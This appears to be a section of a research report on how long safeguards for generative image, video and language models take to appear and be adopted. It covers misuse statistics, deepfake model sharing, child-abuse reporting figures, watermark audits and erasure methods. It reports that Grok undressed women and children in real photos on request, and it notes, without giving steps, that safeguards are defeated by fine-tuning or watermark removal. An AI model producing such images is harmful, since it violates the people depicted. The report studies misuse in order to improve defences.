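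Laboratory experiments can measure how much time, money or skill it takes to defeat a safeguard, but not how many people would give up at that point or switch to a less protected model. With open weights, only one person may have to defeat the safeguard, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

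## Field data on misuse and on which safeguards developers use

In 2025, open-weight video generators became roughly as realistic as image generators had been in 2022, and most of their developers reported few or no safeguards. Concept erasure for diffusion models was more than two years old by then. Much of the field data therefore concerns existing safeguards that developers did not use.

### Which video models people use for sexual content

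Kamachee and colleagues studied how people use downloaded video models by counting online traces of that use. In October 2025 they listed the general-purpose video models on Hugging Face with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, which gave them ten model families. They then looked at over 50 websites, chat servers and apps. Most had no usable search counts, so the final sample came from six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models to escape its moderation.

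The team searched for each model's name in three sexual-content forums and three general forums on Reddit. On Civitai, it compared results with the site's adult-content filter on and off. It then divided each model family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results, so a ratio above 1 means people used the family disproportionately for sexual content.

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40% of the hits in the sexual forums and 16% in the general ones, a ratio of 2.54. It also accounted for 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and its archive, and 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

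| Model family | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models on Civitai and its archive | Ratio for videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | Not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues describe all four families as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 in every column. Wan's ratio for videos is low partly because it had 91% of the non-sexual videos, which capped the ratio at 1.10.

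The counts have other limits. A search hit could be a complaint that a model is bad at generating nudity. The team also used sexual content in general as a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. Some of the content it counted would have been fictional or consensual.

### What ten developers reported

The same team read the technical reports and licences for the ten families and wrote to all ten developers. Only the developer of CogVideoX replied, and the reply was brief.

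| Measure | Developers who mentioned it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content out of the training data | 2 of 10 | Wan, in one sentence; CogVideoX, by email |
| Erasure, safety fine-tuning or tamper resistance | 0 | |
| Testing whether the model makes sexual content | 2 | Cosmos, in its report; CogVideoX, by email |
| Repeating such tests after hostile fine-tuning | 0 | |
| Staged release | 0 | |
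| A licence term against NCII | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

The developers of LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 mentioned none of these measures. The most common measure, a licence term, is also the hardest to enforce once people have the weights. The lack of testing after fine-tuning matters because much of the misuse involves modified versions of a model. Civitai hosts thousands of small add-on files that adapt video models to produce sexual content, and a test of the original model would not show what these files add.

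A developer may have done safety work that its reports don't mention. Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English, and several of the companies are based in countries where English is not the main language. Companies may also choose not to disclose safety work because disclosure invites criticism.

Wan complicates the case for filtering training data. Alibaba wrote that it had scored all its training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. The filter may have been weak, or users may have trained the model on sexual content afterwards. Alibaba gave no further details and did not answer the team's questions, so outsiders cannot tell why the filtering did not prevent this use.

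### Stable Diffusion with and without filtered data

Stability AI's image models offer a better test, because the company changed its policy on training data between versions. Stable Diffusion 1.x was trained on web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company used LAION's labels to remove adult content from the training data. Users complained, and one wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the model because it could not generate sexual content. SDXL followed in July 2023, and Kamachee and colleagues infer from its popularity for generating sexual content that Stability AI had gone back to unfiltered data. SDXL's technical report does not mention whether the data was filtered.

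The team used three search terms to look on Civitai for sexual images made with each generation, and counted the fine-tuned models derived from each.

| Generation | Hits for sexual images | Sexual models | Sexual models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 |

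The first column suggests that filtering cut sexual use by a factor of 1,400. That greatly overstates the effect, because people made far less of everything with version 2.x. The published ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models derived from 1.x and only about 930 from 2.x. The gap in sexual models therefore has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{37{,}075}{186}}_{\approx\,199} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\frac{76{,}000}{930}}_{\text{popularity, } \approx\, 81} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.49}{0.20}}_{\text{sexual share, } \approx\, 2.5}$$

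Popularity accounts for most of the 199-fold difference. The ratio in the last column is fairer because it compares sexual models with other models from the same generation. By that measure, filtering was associated with a fall of about 60%. Gandikota and colleagues' laboratory comparison of versions 1.4 and 2.0 is consistent with a fall.

However, the ratio may understate the effect of filtering. If the complaints on Reddit are typical, some people avoided 2.x because of the filter, so filtering also caused part of the fall in popularity. But 2.x was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists, which would have put off people with no interest in sexual images. The true effect on sexual use is probably a factor of between 2.5 and 199, and the search counts do not narrow that range.

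The ratio rose again with SDXL, the next generation, which strengthens the case that the data mattered. SDXL also shows that developers can stop using a safeguard. Stability AI adopted filtering eight months after LAION published its labels and seems to have dropped it eight months later.

When OpenAI opened access to DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it reported filtering the training data, blocking explicit prompts and celebrity names, checking finished images and suspending suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people on a large scale.

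### Deepfake models for download

People who want images of a particular person can often download a model that someone else has already adapted. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 such models on Hugging Face and Civitai. Most were on Civitai, and most were variants of Stable Diffusion or FLUX. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, ranging from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

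Many of these models had descriptions or tags that signalled sexual intent, though some may have harmless uses, and a download is not proof of abuse. The number of downloads also shows how widely fine-tuned models can spread once someone publishes them.

Civitai banned AI models that depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched the main sharing sites for terms often associated with non-consensual intimate imagery or child abuse imagery and found more than 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai. They caution that such a term in a model's name does not establish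 what the model is for.

### Reports of AI-generated child abuse material

The best-known figures on harm come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline receives reports from technology companies and the public in the United States. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gave 1.5 million for 2025, but a later version of its *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives "more than 400,000" for the same year.

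Amazon accounts for nearly all of the difference. It had scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models, and reported 1,098,047 possible matches with child abuse material. None of the matches involved AI-generated images. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 matches and withdrew the other 99.6% as false alarms.

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers and a Senate press release took the total as evidence of very large numbers of AI-made abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, traces this confusion, which had lasted for months, to that single checkbox on the reporting form. A company might tick it because a user had generated an abusive image, because a user had typed a request for one, or because the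 company had found an old photograph in its training data.

NCMEC now divides the 2025 reports by type:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
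| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | 200,000+ |

Depending on the definition, the figure for 2025 could be 7,000, 182,000 (the first three rows), 400,000 or the original 1.5 million. The two middle figures suggest that misuse grew, but nobody can calculate a reliable growth rate because NCMEC has not published the same breakdown for 2024. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If they all carried the AI flag, they would make up almost half of the 67,000 flagged reports that year.

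The figure in the last row is also unstable. An earlier version of NCMEC's page listed 133,000 unclear reports instead of 200,000, while every other row was the same.

Changes in reporting rules affect these counts. NCMEC added an option to mark individual files as AI-made only in October 2023, so companies lacked it for most of that year, when the count was low. Few companies use the option even now. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked about 11,000 files as AI-made, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. New laws can have an even larger effect. After the REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking, reports of it rose by 323% in a year, which NCMEC attributes directly to the new requirement.

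The counts are also biased towards hosted services. OpenAI was able to file about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 because it sees what its users ask for. Abuse of open-weight models goes largely uncounted until the images circulate, so a rise in the total may partly reflect better monitoring of closed models.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, has a more consistent measure. Its analysts examine the material themselves and count only what is criminal under UK law. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which were about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos of all kinds that IWF analysts confirmed that year.

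These figures imply that still images fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 to 4,500. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts then found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The rise looks more dramatic because 2025 was a low year, but the six-month count still came close to the total for all of 2024.

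The number of videos jumped in the year that Alibaba released Wan and other capable open video models spread. The timing is consistent with offenders adopting a new capability before developers had built safeguards for it, but does not prove it. The IWF's figures do not identify the models used, and its analysts find only what they look for or what people send them.

### Grok's image editing

The largest documented failure of the period involved a closed model. On 29 December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature for altering photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real pictures, and it posted the results publicly.

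The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women (*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including an estimated 23,000 of children.

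With a sample that large, chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images, but chance is still unlikely to move it by more than about a fifth. Definitions affect the totals more than chance does. CCDH's total includes men and children, and its estimate for images showing women, almost 2 million, is close to the newspaper's figure. A third analysis, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found 7,751 sexualised images in the busiest hour, fewer than CCDH's average of about 11,000 an hour, so the two must have been counting different things. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented.

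X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical measures to stop it from undressing people on 14 January, 16 days after the launch. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app would still do it. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation that month and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. In July, Jess Asato, a Labour MP, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

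The technology needed to prevent this already existed. Image services had been filtering prompts and finished pictures since DALL-E 2, more than three and a half years earlier. 404 Media had also reported earlier in 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in pictures on request, so xAI had warning. The company had deliberately allowed its video generator to make sexual content. It controlled the servers, so it could have restricted the editing feature before launch as easily as it did afterwards.

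Central control let xAI change the service for every user at once, but the service produced millions of images during 11 days without adequate filters.

The episode also gives reason for caution about the search counts for video models. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues applied their Reddit method to Grok's video generator and got a ratio of 0.58, which made it look less prone to sexual use than Wan. A month later, the number of sexualised images from Grok far exceeded anything they had counted.

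### How many image generators mark their output

The evidence on watermarks is better, because outsiders can make a picture and inspect it. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators, chosen mainly from the top results in Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each, one showing a PhD student and the other an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files for metadata and known watermarks, and read each service's documentation and any public code.

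Researchers found a machine-readable mark in pictures from 19 of the 50 services (38%), though five of those marked only some of their pictures. The share that marked pictures depended heavily on who ran the service.

| Type of service | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Companies using their own model, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney | 8 of 10 |
| Apps that name the outside model they use | 6 of 15 |
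| Open models and demonstrations hosted on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Apps using other people's models under their own brand | 3 of 15 |

Twelve of the services used metadata, which social networks often strip when people share a picture. Only eight used an invisible watermark. Four services always added a visible label, and another five added one that users could remove, sometimes for a fee.

Watermarks provided by a model's developer were often missing from the apps people used. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both provide open-source watermarking code for some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in many apps built on those models, or in pictures from the most downloaded Stable Diffusion versions on Hugging Face. The code is separate from the model's weights, so an app developer can leave it out without meaning to. Since March 2023, Stable Signature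 had offered a way around this by putting the mark into the model's decoder.

The 38% is a share of services, and the large companies at the top of the table make far more images than most of the apps below them, so the share of AI images that start out with a mark is probably much higher. The test could also miss an undisclosed watermark, because the team could only look for marks with a public detector.

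Commercial incentives explain part of the pattern. Customers often want pictures that don't look artificial, so the maker of a small app has little to gain from labels. A company that also runs a search engine or a social network has more reason to mark images, because marks help it limit deepfakes on its platform and keep synthetic images out of its training data.

Adoption has continued since the audit. Amazon states that its own image models add an invisible watermark to every picture and attach signed metadata by default. *AI Watermarking* (2026) still describes tagging of AI output as "limited but growing" and most common for images.

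The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form so that it can be detected as AI-generated, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, two years after the Act became law. The Commission published its final code of practice on 10 June and its guidelines on 20 July, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), so companies had less than two weeks with the complete guidance. The requirement covers finished systems such as apps, so it does not oblige a developer who publishes only a model's weights to build in a watermark.

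### Inventing a tool and adopting it

The time from a release to default use has two parts:

$$\text{lag to default use} = \text{time to invent the tool} + \text{time to adopt it}$$

Research can shorten only the first part of the lag. For several safeguards, the second part has been much longer, and in most of these cases it has not ended.

| Safeguard | Available since | Use found later |
|---|---|---|
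| Labels for filtering sexual images out of web data | March 2022 | 2 of 10 open video developers reported any such filtering in 2025 |
| Prompt and output filters for image services | April 2022 | xAI restricted Grok's editing in January 2026, after mass misuse |
| Signed C2PA metadata | 2022 | 5 of 50 image generators in 2025 |
| Concept erasure for diffusion models | March 2023 | None of the 10 video developers reported it in 2025 |
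| Watermark built into a diffusion decoder | March 2023 | 8 of 50 generators had an invisible watermark of any kind in 2025 |

Researchers invented concept erasure seven months after Stable Diffusion's public release. Thirty-one months later, no developer in the video sample reported using it. The change from images to video does little to excuse this, since Kamachee and colleagues point out that the same algorithms work on video diffusion models. They cite Liu and Tan, who had applied erasure to text-to-video models by July 2024, before Alibaba released Wan.

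Developers have a reasonable objection to adopting erasure, because outside testers have repeatedly recovered erased concepts. A company might prefer to wait for a method that withstands such testing. Kamachee and colleagues agree that most current methods are brittle. They mention a newer method from July 2025, whose creators report that it resisted 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. This claim also needs outside testing.

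The objection is weaker for the other rows. Filtering training data requires no new science, and the experience with Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests that even an imperfect filter reduces misuse. But Stability AI also lost users to its own older model, which may be why developers hesitate. A hosted service like Grok has less risk of losing users this way, since they cannot keep running the unfiltered version.

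## Whether the lag is getting shorter

The time between a usable model's release and the first published safeguard for its paradigm shows no clear trend. It has ranged from 2 to 17 months, and the short lags are not all recent. None of these paradigms has an established, independently tested method yet, so no one can tell whether the wait for one is changing. Filters and metadata were used by default immediately, but safeguards built into a model's weights have taken years to reach default use.

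### The dates side by side

In the next table, each time is counted from when outsiders could first download a model good enough to be worth protecting. "Unfinished" means that no published record shows anyone reaching the stage by 5 December 2026, and the number after it is how many full months had passed by then.

DE-FAKE, which Zeyang Sha and colleagues published in October 2022, was an early detector for images from text-to-image models. FLUX.2 is an image model that Black Forest Labs released in November 2025. *Obliviate* cites it as a leading model that already reflects research on concept erasure, but does not say how the company used the technique.

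| Paradigm and safeguard | Clock starts | First method | Independently tested method | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN images: detector | StyleGAN code, February 2019 | Wang and colleagues' detector, December 2019 (10 months) | Unfinished, over 90 | No reliable record |
| Diffusion images: detector | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | DE-FAKE, October 2022 (2) | Unfinished, over 51 | No reliable record |
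| Diffusion images: erasure | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | ESD, March 2023 (7) | Unfinished, over 51 | One developer: FLUX.2, November 2025 (39) |
| Diffusion images: built-in watermark | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Stable Signature, March 2023 (7) | Unfinished, over 51 | Unfinished for open models, over 51 |
| Open language weights: tamper resistance | LLaMA leak, March 2023 | TAR, August 2024 (17) | Unfinished, over 45 | Unfinished, over 45 |
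| Autoregressive images: built-in watermark | LlamaGen, June 2024 | Safe-VAR, March 2025 (9) | Unfinished, over 29 | Unfinished for open models, over 29 |
| Autoregressive images: erasure | LlamaGen, June 2024 | EAR, June 2025 (12) | Unfinished, over 29 | Unfinished, over 29 |
| Autoregressive images: detector | LlamaGen, June 2024 | D³QE, October 2025 (16) | Unfinished, over 29 | No reliable record |
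| Diffusion language models: safety training | LLaDA, February 2025 | MOSA, August 2025 (6) | Unfinished, over 21 | Unfinished, over 21 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the lag for tamper resistance would be 14 months instead of 17 if RepNoise, from May 2024, counted as the first method.

### Concept erasure

Erasure is the best safeguard to compare across paradigms because EAR and VARE both adapted ideas from diffusion models. Gandikota and colleagues posted ESD on 13 March 2023, 203 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. Fan and colleagues posted EAR 149 days after DeepSeek released Janus-Pro on 27 January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek Janus-Pro*). By these dates, the lag fell by 54 days, from about seven months to five, but a single conference deadline could explain the difference.

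Measuring the lag to VARE gives a different answer. *Closing the Safety Gap* introduced VARE in September 2025, nine months after Infinity's release and 17 months after VAR's. The next table shows lags in months, measured from matching starting points.

| Clock starts at | Diffusion models | Autoregressive models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Latent diffusion to ESD: 15 | VAR to VARE: 17 | 2 longer |
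| First capable open weights | Stable Diffusion to ESD: 7 | LlamaGen to EAR: 12 | 5 longer |
| The model the team worked on | Stable Diffusion to ESD: 7 | Janus-Pro to EAR: 5; Infinity to VARE: 9 | 2 shorter or 2 longer |
| Start of mass use | DreamBooth to ESD: 6 | GPT-4o images to EAR: 3 | 3 shorter |

Whether the lag shrank therefore depends on the starting point chosen. Mixing the rows can exaggerate the change in either direction. For instance, measuring from the releases of Stable Diffusion and VAR makes the lag appear to more than double, from 7 months to 17, but VAR did not accept text prompts, so nobody could ask it for a forbidden subject by name.

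Measuring the lag from the start of mass use makes the recent lag look too short. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's weights private, so outsiders could not apply EAR to it.

A less obvious problem with measuring from the release of the model a team worked on is that researchers like to work on recent models, so the interval partly reflects how new the model was when they chose it. In June 2026, *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposed further erasure methods for next-scale models. If either team had chosen a model released that March, the measured lag would be three months, even though VARE had already been out for nine months.

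The fairest comparison probably measures the lag from the release of the first capable open weights, and by that measure it grew from 7 months for Stable Diffusion to 12 for LlamaGen. But Stable Diffusion quickly became a popular product that people ran at home, while LlamaGen mainly interested researchers. The year without an erasure method for LlamaGen therefore probably exposed far fewer people to harm than the seven months without one for Stable Diffusion.

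### Watermarks, detectors and LLaDA

The results for watermarks also depend on the starting date. The wait for a built-in watermark grew from seven months to nine if the count for autoregressive models starts at LlamaGen, but fell to six for BitMark if the count starts at Infinity.

The lag for detectors seems to have grown, from 2 months for diffusion images to 16 for autoregressive ones. In autumn 2025, Zhang et al. and Damm et al. both still described a shortage of detectors aimed at autoregressive images. However, three older detectors already worked well on such images in Damm et al.'s tests, which suggests that the shortage mattered less than it might seem. The longer lag may simply reflect little need for a specialised detector.

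LLaDA, the language model that generates text by diffusion, is a more encouraging case. Xie and colleagues published the first defence, MOSA, within six months, and two more, from Jeung and colleagues and from Li and colleagues, followed a month later. The closer precedent is Llama 2's refusal training, which came about four months after LLaMA leaked. Comparing MOSA's six months with TAR's 17 would be misleading, because resisting tampering is a much harder problem than teaching a model to refuse.

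### How much five cases can show

A simple test counts each paradigm once. It uses erasure for the two kinds of image model that have it and the detector for GANs. The lags to a first method, in order of the paradigms' release, are 10, 7, 17, 12 and 6 months. The later paradigm has the shorter lag in six of the ten possible pairs. If the lags were in random order, this would be true of at least six pairs 41% of the time.

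Measuring the autoregressive lag from Janus-Pro instead of LlamaGen shortens it from 12 to 5 and raises the count to seven pairs. Chance alone would produce at least seven 24% of the time, so the evidence is still weak. The cases also involve different safeguards, so even if each lag were shorter than the one before, the later problems might only have been easier.

All of these are the publication dates of papers. EAR counts as a first method even though it damaged Janus-Pro's images. If a team had waited for a more usable version before publishing, the measured lag would have been longer.

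### Possible reasons for a shorter lag

Whether a model's weights are public is the clearest influence on when the first methods appear. Researchers waited 53 months for an erasure method after OpenAI announced DALL-E, whose full weights it never released. For Stable Diffusion, Janus-Pro, Infinity and LLaDA, which all had public weights, the wait was five to nine months, roughly the length of a research project. *Obliviate*, published in June 2026, still drew from a small pool of available autoregressive models, partly because some competing systems were not public. Stable Diffusion's weights were already public in 2022, so access cannot explain any shortening of the lag since then.

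Reusable designs could save more time in future. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a single method that works on two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and on Infinity. The method replaces a bottleneck layer, which all three models have, with a network trained to do the same job while separating its activity into distinct features. A developer can then switch off the features linked to an unwanted concept. If the next kind of model has a similar layer, researchers may be able to adapt the method quickly.

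The record so far is less promising. Text watermarks had been available since January 2023, and *BitMark* (2025) built on them. Yet the first watermark for autoregressive image tokens came 11 months after LlamaGen, a longer wait than for Stable Signature. Yang and colleagues also report that applying existing erasure methods directly to next-scale models ruins the images.

A larger number of research teams would shorten the wait for a first method even if no team worked any faster, because only the quickest one counts. Suppose every team needs at least $t_0$ months, plus a random delay that averages $m$ months and follows an exponential distribution. With $n$ teams working independently, the first finishes after an average of

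$$t_0 + \frac{m}{n} \text{ months}.$$

If $t_0$ is 4 and $m$ is 12, one team takes 16 months on average, the first of four teams to finish takes 7, and the first of twelve takes 5. The first few extra teams therefore shorten the lag a lot, and later ones barely change it. Work on diffusion models may have had enough teams early on that more would have made little difference, since two other groups published erasure methods, Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not, in the same month as ESD.

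AI help with research is the hardest explanation to test. Every first method in the table had appeared by October 2025, before the much more capable research agents of 2026. Three erasure methods for autoregressive models appeared in June 2026, but this was long after the paradigm's first capable models, and the methods' dates cannot show what AI assistance contributed. A paradigm that begins in 2026 or later would be a better test.

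### More papers, older models

Larger studies of the research record cast doubt on the idea that more research automatically keeps pace with new models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, an audit first released in May 2026, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They scored the models with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they calculated

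$$\text{gap} = \text{score of the best model available when the test took place} - \text{score of the best model tested}.$$

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the lag is uncertain, because only 18% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication.

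| Assumption about test dates | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Testing on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Testing 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Testing 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scored papers that stated a date | 3.52 |

The gap remained positive and kept widening under every assumed delay. This does not prove that researchers are falling further behind in time, because the gap in points would also grow if they stayed exactly six months behind while the best models started improving faster.

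Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the age of the newest model named in each paper. The average rose from about 4 months in the first quarter of 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the quarterly number of relevant records they found in PubMed, a database of medical papers, grew 45-fold, from 52 to 2,346.

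Some of that rise was automatic, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter and papers that still use it fall further behind. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that researchers offset 56% of this drift by moving to newer models.

The most rigorous studies, randomised trials, tested the oldest models, with a median age of 21 months compared with 3 months for preprints. This gap seems to come mainly from the choice of model rather than the time trials take. About 62% of the trials used a discontinued model family. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other work, though this comparison included only 22 trials and could have missed a modest difference. Some safety research also relies on old models. For example, Cai and colleagues tested their 2026 erasure method on a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion.

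Both audits show that a field can produce far more papers while its tests cover increasingly outdated models. They are only indirect evidence about the safety lag, because neither examined safeguards for new paradigms.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks for language models. Researchers released 57 in 2023, a rise of 307% on the year before. The number fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke links the surge to GPT-4 and suggests that the field is now refining its tests instead of adding new ones. However, the catalogue may have missed some newer benchmarks, and its count for 2026 is incomplete.

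Having many benchmarks does not guarantee up-to-date testing. Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 benchmarks, or 70%, as stale. Benchmarks can also define the same measure differently. One benchmark's "attack success rate" may count every successful attack, while another's counts only distinct strategies or grades the severity of each answer. A new safeguard may therefore appear to improve on an old one because the measure changed.

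### The wait for a tested method

Leaving out safeguards that are not yet dependable can make the lag appear to shrink when it hasn't changed. Suppose half of all safeguards always take 6 months to become dependable and the other half always take 36. For paradigms that are five years old, all the safeguards are dependable, and their average lag is 21 months. For paradigms that are two years old, only the faster half are dependable, so the average is 6 months. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the lag had fallen by 15 months.

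The table of dates has no finished cases in its column for independently tested methods, so there is nothing to average. The unfinished cases still contain useful information. Counting one clock each for diffusion images, open language weights, autoregressive images and diffusion language models gives 51 + 45 + 29 + 21 = 146 months without a success. If the chance of success were the same every month, at $p$, the probability of such a long run of failures would be

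$$(1-p)^{146}.$$

This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 2%, which corresponds to an average wait of 49 months. On these assumptions, the record is hard to reconcile with an average wait much shorter than four years.

The calculation is crude because researchers have paid far more attention to some paradigms than to others. The result also depends on how much a safeguard must achieve to count. Some edited diffusion models have resisted outside attempts to restore an artist's style. If such narrow successes counted, the lag for diffusion models would already have ended, and the result would be weaker.

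Outside testing of the newer safeguards has begun, with discouraging results. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) found that most of the recent watermarks it examined could be removed with little damage to the picture and without access to the model or the secret key. In the *Obliviate* team's tests, EAR reduced nudity from 19% of images to under 1% on one set of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, but only from 62% to 28% on another set, which people had checked by hand. The team's paper leaves for future work a test of its own method against attackers who adapt to it.

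Outside evaluators of closed language models often need to finish before the developer releases the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model, and its strict usage limit prevents them from running large tests in the time they have.

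Harder tests can also be expensive. One evaluation company told Axios that to make a harder cybersecurity test, it would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. These accounts come from a small number of testers and do not give an average testing time. If they are typical, more testing will have to happen after release, and the lag to a tested method will grow even if evaluators work as quickly as before.

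### Default use

Developers can switch on a safeguard immediately if it already works with the new model. The lag was zero for Stability AI's image filter, Llama 2's refusal training, and the filters and metadata on GPT-4o's images, so it could not get shorter. The launch of Grok's photo editing showed that the lag would not necessarily stay at zero.

Safeguards built into the weights have taken much longer. If FLUX.2 counts as default use of erasure, the lag was 39 months from Stable Diffusion's release and 32 months from ESD's publication. It may not count, because default use means adoption by leading models in general, and FLUX.2 comes from one developer. None of the ten open video developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied in 2025 reported using erasure.

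If a leading autoregressive image model ships with erasure before September 2027, the lag, measured from LlamaGen's release, will be shorter than the 39 months it was for diffusion models. That may never happen, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the research. *Obliviate* points out that there may be little demand for erasure methods designed for autoregressive models if developers continue to prefer diffusion.

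## Theories of release timing

If safeguards arrive months after the models they protect, developers could release models later. Whether that would help depends on what other people can do in the meantime. Theories about the timing of new technology differ on whether the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, slow lawmaking or too little time for defenders to prepare.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The oldest of these theories comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a policy blog, quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

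Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Later generations knew about both but found cars very hard to change.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to rely on one. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies.

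Publishing a model's weights is one of the hardest decisions to correct, by Collingridge's definition. X took 16 days to restrict Grok's photo editing, far too long, but the change then applied to everyone using the feature on X. By contrast, Stability AI had no way to change the copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

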